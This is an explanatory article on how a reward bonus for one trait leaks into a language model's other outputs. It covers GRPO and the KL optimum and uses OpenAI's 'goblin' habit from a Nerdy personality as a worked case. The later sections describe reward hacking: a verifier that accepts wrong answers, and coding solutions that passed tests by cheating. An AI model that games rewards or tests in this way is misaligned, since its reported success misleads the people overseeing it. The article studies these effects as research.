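# How rewarding one trait changes a language model's other outputs, and how to detect and bound the spread

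## What is a trait bonus, and how does it act on a language model?

A trait bonus is a term that developers add to the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. Its purpose is to make the trained model show more of one trait, such as a playful style or candour about its own mistakes. During training, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The bonus raises the score of answers that show the trait. Often it applies only under a stated condition, called the *intended condition*, such as when the user has picked a certain personality from a menu.

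Developers do this because users care about a chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the wider practice character training and gives Anthropic's Claude 3 as an early example. Anthropic wanted that model to show curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell outlined the procedure in a podcast interview. Researchers write down a trait, and the model generates questions relevant to it that a person might ask. The model then answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait, without any human data. Companies have published little about the results, and Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the core trade-offs of character training remain unknown.

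### The policy and the reward model

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Saying that a model "likes puns" is shorthand for the rate at which it produces them. For example, responses that contain a pun might have a total probability of 1% on a certain kind of prompt.

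A *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to raise that score. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs the score. Some instead prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge and score the responses.

The usual training data for a reward model are *preference pairs*: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those labels to scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

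$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

so equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training picks the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, only differences matter here: add the same constant to every score and the probabilities stay where they were.

A trait bonus is added to this reward. In the simplest form, a response receives $r(x,y) + b$ if it shows the trait and the prompt meets the intended condition, and $r(x,y)$ otherwise. Real bonuses are often graded scores from a judge, but the yes-or-no version is enough to show how they work.

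### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning itself. For each prompt it samples a group of answers from the current policy and scores them all. It then standardises the scores within the group: it subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

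The result $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how much one step can change the model.

Suppose a prompt yields four equally good answers, each with a reward of 1.0, and one contains a pun that earns a bonus of 0.2. The mean reward is then 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the punning answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update moves the policy towards the punning answer and away from the other three, even though they are just as good.

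If the bonus is cut to 0.02, the mean falls to 1.005 and the standard deviation shrinks tenfold, but the advantages don't change. The size of the bonus cancels when the answers in a group differ only in the trait. It matters when the answers also differ in quality, because the standard deviation then reflects those differences and a small bonus stays small relative to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general form of this bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division for that reason.

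The bonus also has no effect unless some answers in a group earn it and others don't. *RePO* (2025) notes that when every sample earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. Similarly, a bonus that every answer earns cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If 1% of answers show the trait and each group has eight answers, only about 8% of groups contain an example, and the bonus does nothing in the rest. A rare trait can therefore become more common slowly at first and then faster, because each rise in its rate puts it into more groups.

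### The KL penalty and the optimum

Left alone, the algorithm would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including gibberish that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective:

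$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right)$$

The first part is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If training ruled out responses that held half of the reference policy's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL isn't a true distance, because the divergence from A to B generally differs from that from B to A. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat, so a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

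This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective for one prompt and rearranging leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov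 in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The effect of a bonus follows in one line. Take two training runs that are identical except that one includes a bonus $b$ for puns. In that run every response with a pun picks up an extra factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$ and every other response picks up nothing. $Z(x)$ changes too, but it divides both kinds of response alike, so it drops out of the odds:

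$$\text{odds with the bonus} = e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds without it}$$

A trait with rate $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. If $b = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies these odds by $e^{b/\beta} = e^2$, or about 7.4. A pun rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 0.0101, which the bonus raises to 0.0746, a rate of 6.9%. The same bonus would raise a trait's rate from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 88%.

The baseline in this comparison is the policy that results from the same training without the bonus, which may differ from the reference policy. The ordinary reward may already favour or penalise puns, and the formula does not attribute that effect to the bonus.

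Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, small changes to it can change the trait's odds a lot. At $\beta = 0.05$, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55, which raises the trait from 1% to more than a third of answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model with $\beta = 0.02$. At that value, the formula gives a factor of about 22,000 for the same bonus, which would take the trait from 1% to over 99%.

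Such a number is not a reliable forecast. The effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to $\beta$, on the scale of the rewards in use. As Lamparth and colleagues observe, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. GRPO rescales the rewards of every group when it standardises them. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 enters the update as 0.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy moves toward a factor of about 55, not 7.4, for as long as the spread stays at that level. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps, usually before the policy reaches the optimum. The KL penalty is still the most popular way to restrain the policy in training on human feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems have switched it off.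 Then $\beta$ is zero, the formula has no finite answer, and the length of training and the size of its steps determine how much the trait increases.

### Two separate errors

The factor $e^{b/\beta}$ applies to whatever feature of a response actually earns the extra reward, even if it isn't the trait the developer had in mind. Two errors are therefore possible, and one can occur without the other.

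The *stand-in error* is a flaw in the reward. The developer wants playfulness, but the reward favours something that tends to accompany it, such as words for magical creatures. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty and much else into one number. The preference pairs may not contain enough information to separate the features. If nearly every playful answer in the data also mentions a goblin, a score for goblins fits the labels about as well as a score for playfulness does, and adding more pairs of the same sort would not help.

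*Leakage* is a change in the policy's behaviour that the trait bonus causes outside the intended condition. It can occur even when the reward is flawless. For example, a model rewarded for good jokes in a "playful" setting might also joke with a bereaved user who never chose that setting, which is leakage without stand-in error. If a model instead fills its playful answers with goblins but its other answers don't change, it shows stand-in error without leakage.

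The two can also occur together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case, in which a reward for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Mentions of these creatures became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it.

### The leakage ratio

A change counts as leakage only if the bonus caused it. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, length of training and much else, so a rise in puns between two releases could have several causes. Comparing two runs that differ only in the bonus isolates its effect. Where no second run exists, researchers have to rely on a before-and-after comparison, which leaves the other changes as possible explanations.

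To compare cases, it helps to have one number for how much of the effect escaped. The *leakage ratio* is the change in the log-odds of a behaviour outside the intended condition, divided by the change inside it:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{change in } \log \frac{p}{1-p} \text{ outside}}{\text{change in } \log \frac{p}{1-p} \text{ inside}}$$

This is the present reference's own measure and not an established one. Some invented rates show how it works:

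| Prompts | Pun rate without the bonus | Pun rate with the bonus | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the intended condition | 1% | 7% | 2.01 |
| Outside it | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.10 |

The ratio is 1.10 divided by 2.01, or 0.55. It uses log-odds because, in the formula above, a bonus shifts the log-odds by exactly $b/\beta$ whatever the starting rate. A ratio of 0.55 therefore means that the policy outside the condition moved about as far as it would have if a bonus 55% as large had been applied there. In percentage points the spread looks much smaller, 0.4 outside against 6 inside, mostly because puns were so rare outside the condition to begin with.

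A ratio of 1 means the shift was the same size inside and outside the condition. A ratio of 0 means no leakage, which the formula for the optimum implies because it optimizes each prompt separately. The ratio is negative if the behaviour became rarer outside the condition but more common inside it. If the bonus barely changed the behaviour inside the condition, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is best ignored.

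Comparing rates of a rare behaviour also requires large samples. In 1,000 answers, pun rates of 0.2% and 0.6% mean two puns and six, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 20,000 answers, they mean 40 and 120, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

The ratio does not reflect how many prompts fall inside and outside the playful setting. Suppose 5% of a service's 100,000 daily answers fall inside it. At the rates in the table, the bonus adds 300 puns a day inside the setting and 380 outside it, so more than half of the extra puns reach people who did not ask for them.

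## What happened when OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality?

Until March 2026, ChatGPT offered a personality called Nerdy. Users who selected it got the ordinary model with an extra *system prompt*, instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language that would undercut pretension. OpenAI trained its models to follow the prompt by rewarding the Nerdy style only when the prompt was present. This reward was a trait bonus, and the prompt was its intended condition.

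### How OpenAI traced the habit

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise in "goblin" did not worry anyone much at the time.

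After GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026, employees and users noticed a larger rise. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quoted some of the phrases users had reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

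OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

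That finding could explain why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it mentioned them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions under the prompt increased, mentions without it increased by nearly the same proportion.

### What the percentages imply

OpenAI's two shares are enough to compare the goblin rate inside the Nerdy setting with the rate outside it. Nerdy responses had 66.7% of the mentions in 2.5% of the responses, which is 26.7 times the average rate for ChatGPT. All the other responses had 33.3% of the mentions in 97.5% of the responses, about a third of the average rate. Dividing one by the other gives

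$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78$$

so goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The same figure limits how common they can have been outside. If OpenAI counted each response at most once, then even a goblin in every single Nerdy response would mean a goblin in only 1.3% of the others.

With a gap that large, it is tempting to conclude that the habit mostly stayed where the reward applied. But the gap compares levels, and leakage is about change. The invented rates below are 78 times apart, and both triple during training:

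| Prompts | Goblin rate before | Goblin rate after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 2% | 6% | 4 | 1.14 |
| Without it | 0.0256% | 0.0769% | 0.05 | 1.10 |

The leakage ratio is 1.10 divided by 1.14, or 0.96. When a behaviour is rare, its odds are almost the same as its rate, so tripling the rate adds about log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate. If a rare word's rate grows by the same factor inside and outside the setting, the leakage ratio is therefore close to 1, even when, as here, nearly all of the percentage-point increase happens inside the setting.

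The word also has to be rare inside the setting. If the Nerdy rate had gone from 20% to 60% instead, its log-odds would have changed by 1.79 and the ratio would have been about 0.62. OpenAI published few absolute rates, so the exact ratio for its models is unknown. Either figure would mean that a large part of the effect spread outside the Nerdy setting.

### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit without the setting

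GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, never had a Nerdy personality, but its answers in live use mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did. OpenAI's explanation involves supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A model generated some of those examples during earlier reinforcement learning.

In the loop OpenAI describes, the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often during training. Developers then reuse some of its answers as SFT examples, and a model trained on them learns to mention creatures by imitation. The Nerdy reward applied under only one prompt, but a model trained on an SFT example learns its wording under whatever prompt accompanies it.

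As a made-up example of how this could spread a habit, suppose a tenth of the reused answers come from Nerdy sessions, and 5% of those mention a goblin, compared with 0.1% of the other answers. About 0.6% of the whole pool then mentions goblins. If developers remove the Nerdy prompt from the examples before training, a model that imitates the pool will mention goblins in its ordinary answers at that same rate, six times the old one, even though goblins were never rewarded in ordinary answers. OpenAI's report doesn't specify whether the reused answers kept their Nerdy prompts. This matters because imitation alone only copies a rate. For the habit to grow, the examples must contain more goblins than the model would otherwise produce under the same prompts, which can happen if developers mix in Nerdy answers without their prompts or keep the highest-scoring answers.

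OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", though it gave no count. When it investigated further, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of that drop would have happened without any change to the model. If former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds, leaving the third that already appeared elsewhere.

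OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI expected the changes to make out-of-place mentions of goblins less likely, but its report included no measurement of their effect.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed at once that it often mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions there: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The line made an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Mother Jones credits Wired with the first report, on 28 April. OpenAI published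 its explanation the next day.

OpenAI's explanation included a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who wanted the goblins back. Those lines suppress the habit only while they are in the model's prompt, and they don't change its weights. Before OpenAI explained anything, the academic Ethan Mollick had guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction, because developers keep system prompts as short as they can. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post.

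### How strong OpenAI's evidence is

OpenAI concludes, fairly cautiously, that the evidence taken together "suggests" the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. This conclusion requires both that the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of creatures and that this reward caused the increase elsewhere.

The evidence that the reward favoured creatures is reasonably good, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task, so differences in topic can't explain the higher scores. The 76.2% figure is harder to interpret. It is the share of datasets in which answers mentioning creatures scored higher, by however small a margin. OpenAI gave no effect sizes and did not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 about 1.3% of the time. With 21 datasets, the result would be decent evidence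 of a preference if OpenAI had suspected this reward from the start, but weaker evidence if it picked this reward out of dozens because it looked unusual. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, which points to a stand-in error. Even a large and reliable difference in scores would not prove one, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and a flawless reward for playfulness should also score it higher. Testing for the error would require comparing the scores of paired answers that differ only in the creature. The source of the preference is also unclear. Mother Jones describes rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI did not specify whether people or a model produced the Nerdy scores.

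The claim about spread has a bigger gap, because OpenAI published no training run without the bonus. Complete leakage would make creature mentions grow in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, but so could a cause unrelated to the Nerdy reward. If some other part of the training, such as a general reward for vivid writing, tripled the use of creature words everywhere, mentions would grow by the same proportion under both kinds of prompt. The leakage ratio would then be near 1 even if nothing had leaked from the bonus.

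OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly, whereas goblins clustered in the Nerdy setting. But the clustering is weak evidence about the reward. If both rates grew by the same factor, the gap between them did not change, so the growth that OpenAI tracked can't have created it. The Nerdy prompt is a more likely source, since it would draw playful metaphors out of a model that had never received the bonus. OpenAI itself says that the prompt partly explained the quirkiness. The kind of person who picks a Nerdy personality may also ask more often about fantasy games, where a goblin is a perfectly sensible thing to mention. (The shares come from live traffic and the growth figures from training samples, so the two may not match exactly.)

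Transfer from the Nerdy training is still the most plausible explanation, and no other has comparable support in the published evidence. OpenAI found that the reward favoured the words whose use rose, and that those words appeared in the next model's training data. It is still unknown how much of the rise the reward caused.

### What people outside OpenAI found

Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, independently confirmed reports that creature words were becoming more common. It posted a chart of how often successive GPT models used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll". Arena itself had not instructed the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

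*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from April 2026 that reproduces Arena's statement, was more sceptical. Its author put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G and given no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced one goblin in ten answers from GPT-5, one from GPT-5.1 and none from the later models. The author took this as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause. After OpenAI's report, the author added a note conceding the point to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had guessed that a few human raters liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their taste.

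The test was poorly suited to detecting the habit, because a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers has a 90% chance of not mentioning them in any of ten answers, and one-word replies leave no room for metaphors. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation.

A more substantial complication comes from Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that ChatGPT used both words well before GPT-5.1. A search of the blogger's old conversations found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 2024 and "goblin" in an answer from March 2025. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* suggests that the words may have come from Tumblr and Reddit, where people often call themselves gremlins or goblins, and cites reported 2024 deals that gave OpenAI access to text from both sites. The evidence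 is one person's chat history, and the link to those deals is a guess, but OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

An early start to the goblin mentions is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since the Nerdy reward could only reinforce mentions the model already produced. But the early start means that the reward probably didn't create the habit, and that some mentions would have appeared outside the Nerdy setting anyway.

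Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came closest to an independent test of the spread. They generated playful answers that all contained the word "goblin" and fine-tuned small open models on them, using a different system prompt for each model. One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained a model with that sentence, its goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under other prompts. When they trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under the others, which included OpenAI's instruction never to talk about them.

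The choice of measure may partly explain why the result for the Nerdy sentence seems to count against OpenAI's account. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues found goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, averaged over three training prompts. With rates about 160 times apart, the habit looks almost perfectly contained when measured in percentage points. But if the untrained model mentioned goblins in one ordinary answer in 10,000, then 0.4% would be a fortyfold increase. OpenAI's 78-fold gap would also look like containment if measured only in percentage points.

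One version of the same experiment resembles OpenAI's situation more closely. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it again under the three prompts. The second round raised the goblin rate from 40.2% to 72.8% under the training prompts and from 46.4% to 68.0% under the others, a leakage ratio of 0.65. If ordinary ChatGPT answers already contained the occasional gremlin in 2024, as Ace Linguist's conversations indicate, the Nerdy training also built on an existing habit, though a far weaker one. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with a reward that acted on a rare word. Their experiment doesn't reproduce what OpenAI did, but it makes broad spread from a Nerdy prompt more credible.

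Goblins were also unusually easy to notice. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, treats the leak as established and argues that people spotted it only because the habit involved a single, searchable noun. A word count would not reveal a small shift in how confident a model sounds or how often it uses a software tool. The essay suggests that such leaks are probably much more common than the known cases. It has no data for that, but OpenAI did not look for goblins until a researcher came across some by chance.

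## Why does a reward given in one context change behaviour in others?

Mentions of goblins became more common in OpenAI's models even without the Nerdy prompt. The formula for the optimal policy appears to rule out such leakage, because it treats each prompt separately. According to the formula, a bonus should change nothing on prompts where developers don't apply it, however strongly it affects the others.

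The formula assumes that the policy can take any distribution on one prompt without changing its distribution on another. A table with a separate row for every prompt would satisfy that assumption, but a language model does not, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and training changes its behaviour only by changing those weights.

The objective also covers only the prompts that developers train on. It averages the reward and the KL penalty over those prompts, so the model's behaviour on any other prompt doesn't change the objective's value.

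### How one update reaches other prompts

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ rises as that weight increases. In its simplest form, a reinforcement learning update adds up the gradients of the sampled answers, each multiplied by its advantage $A_i$ and by a small step size $\eta$:

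$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Now take a response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ that played no part in the update. If the step is small, its log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x'), \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) \big\rangle$$

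An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The one here, called the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, is positive if the weight changes that make the rewarded answer more probable also make $y'$ more probable. *TraPO* (2025) derives an expression of this kind for GRPO. The bonus enters the expression through the advantages $A_i$ of the answers that earned it. Whether the bonus also applies at $x'$ does not affect the result.

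A toy model with three weights shows how this produces leakage. Let the log-odds of a pun be $s + t_{\text{in}}$ in a playful setting and $s + t_{\text{out}}$ in an ordinary one, with the weight $s$ shared. Each reward for a pun in the playful setting raises $s$ and $t_{\text{in}}$ by the same amount. The log-odds therefore rise twice as fast in the playful setting as in the ordinary one, and the leakage ratio is 0.5. If the shared weight counts three times as much, making the log-odds $3s + t_{\text{in}}$ and $3s + t_{\text{out}}$, the ratio is 0.9.

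Leakage in the toy model is also consistent with the formula. Suppose developers also train on ordinary prompts, with a KL penalty and a reward that doesn't depend on puns. The penalty then pushes the pun rate on ordinary prompts back down. In the version with equal weights, training ends with a third of the intended shift in $s$, two-thirds in $t_{\text{in}}$ and minus a third in $t_{\text{out}}$. As the formula requires, $s + t_{\text{in}}$ has then moved by the full shift and $s + t_{\text{out}}$ by zero. The leak is temporary in this case, but a real run may stop before it disappears. If the training set contains no ordinary prompts, or if $\beta$ is zero, nothing in the objective removes it.

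In a real network, some of the sharing happens in the last layer. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer converts them into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the inner product into a part that depends on how similar the features are in the two contexts and a part that depends on how the features themselves change. If the features of different texts never point in opposing directions, the first part raises the log-probability of a rewarded token more than that of any other token, in every other context.

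Tomihari measured feature similarity in two models with about three billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity between different texts was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, and no pair fell below zero. This part of the update therefore makes "goblin" somewhat more likely everywhere when "goblin" is rewarded in a Nerdy answer. Common words such as "the" are largely unaffected because they appear in high-scoring and low-scoring answers alike, and the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the effects mostly cancel. They don't cancel for a distinctive word that appears mainly in the high-scoring answers. The second part of the update can strengthen or offset this effect, so the result does not predict how far a word will spread.

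The features that spread also may not be the ones developers meant to reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small image-reading agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Shape guided the agents' choices more strongly than colour did, although the reward had not distinguished between them. These agents are very different from a chatbot, but the ambiguity resembles the one between playfulness and goblins, because several features earned the same reward and the network's own biases influenced which one carried over.

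### When sharing suppresses a behaviour and when it amplifies it

Updates from other prompts can also make a behaviour less likely. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a two-layer transformer whose task was single-digit multiplication. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the task had 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer.

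In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a program called a *verifier* rewarded the correct answer to each prompt, but it also rewarded one wrong answer. Giving that wrong answer is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a fault in the scoring. Li and colleagues kept the number of faults fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from a different one for each prompt to a single one for all 64.

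Their main measure was the *hack fraction*, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It began at about 12.8%. According to the formula for the optimum, it should stay exactly there. The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer earn the same reward, so both probabilities grow by the same factor. The results were very different:

| Training | Change in hack fraction when each prompt has its own wrong answer | Change when all 64 share one |
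|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, GRPO, step size 0.001 | −9.8 points | +62.3 points |
| Shared weights, Adam, step size 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Shared weights, Adam, step size 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| Separate parameters for each prompt, Adam, step size 0.03 | +16.1 points | +16.4 points |

(Adam is a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. In the runs labelled Adam, the model trained on exact averages over all answers, whereas GRPO used sampled groups of eight.)

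With shared weights, training mostly suppressed wrong answers that only one prompt accepted and amplified a wrong answer that every prompt accepted. With separate parameters, the hack fraction still moved, but by almost the same amount in both cases. In a cleaner control, Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the same transformer. The number of prompts that accepted a wrong answer again stopped making a difference, which is strong evidence that the shared weights had caused this effect.

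The first-order equation explains the two directions. Suppose that sampled answers pass the verifier half the time. On a prompt where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, that answer's reward is 1 and the average is 0.5, so its advantage is +0.5. On a prompt where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is −0.5. If the answer is equally likely on all prompts and they share weights equally, 40 accepting prompts and 24 rejecting ones give a net push of 20 − 12, or +8. With 20 accepting and 44 rejecting, the push is −12. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, the advantages become +0.1 and −0.9, and the push from 40 accepting and 24 rejecting prompts becomes −17.6. Training can therefore amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later.

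Real prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a given mistake. The influence of other prompts therefore depends on what share of the model's tendency to make that mistake lies on prompts where it is accepted, with each prompt weighted by its gradient overlap. Li and colleagues compared the direction this account predicts with the exact influence of other prompts. The two agreed for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. The influences the account leaves out were about as large as the one it describes, so it is a guide to the direction of the overall influence but cannot predict its size.

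Whether training amplified or suppressed wrong answers also depended on the step size. With Adam's two largest steps, training amplified even the wrong answers accepted on only one prompt, and accuracy collapsed. A strong KL penalty kept the model's behaviour in line with the formula. At $\beta = 0.3$, the hack fraction for those answers did not change, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty also blocked the beneficial suppression.

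A trait bonus is different because the ordinary reward outside the Nerdy setting doesn't reject goblins the way a verifier rejects a wrong answer. If answers with and without goblins get the same average score there, those prompts push the model neither towards goblins nor away from them. Only the KL penalty then opposes the push from inside the setting. Li and colleagues' suppression would protect against leakage only if the ordinary reward gave answers with the trait a lower score. That is an inference from their equation, since they tested neither trait bonuses nor large language models.

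They tested a practical consequence of sharing by training a model with both kinds of accepted wrong answer and comparing two repairs to the verifier, each of which removed 64 faults. One repair removed the wrong answer that all prompts shared, and the other removed the 64 separate ones. At a step size of 0.003, final accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared answer. Counting faults would not have revealed this difference, and neither would the training curves, because the verifier's own reward stayed above 97% in both cases.

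### When rewarded outputs become training data

A trait can also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for another model, as in the loop OpenAI described for goblins. The extra ingredient is selection, since developers usually keep the answers that scored well. If they keep answers with the trait at rate $k_1$ and other answers at rate $k_0$, then

$$\text{odds of the trait after selection} = \frac{k_1}{k_0} \times \text{odds before}$$

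Filtering by reward therefore acts like another bonus for the trait. If answers with a goblin are 1.5 times as likely to pass the filter as other answers, and each new model copies the selected answers accurately, a rate of 0.1% rises to 0.15% after one round and about 0.75% after five. If developers drop the original prompts, as in the earlier goblin example, the trait reaches ordinary answers directly.

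Filtering by reward can't remove a behaviour that the reward favours by mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate solutions to a coding task and kept those for which the test file returned "True" without an error. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions kept, or roughly 190, passed by cheating, which the filter could not detect because it checked only the test result. According to Li and colleagues' summary, around 1% of such demonstrations in fine-tuning was enough to prime hacking in the reinforcement learning that followed.

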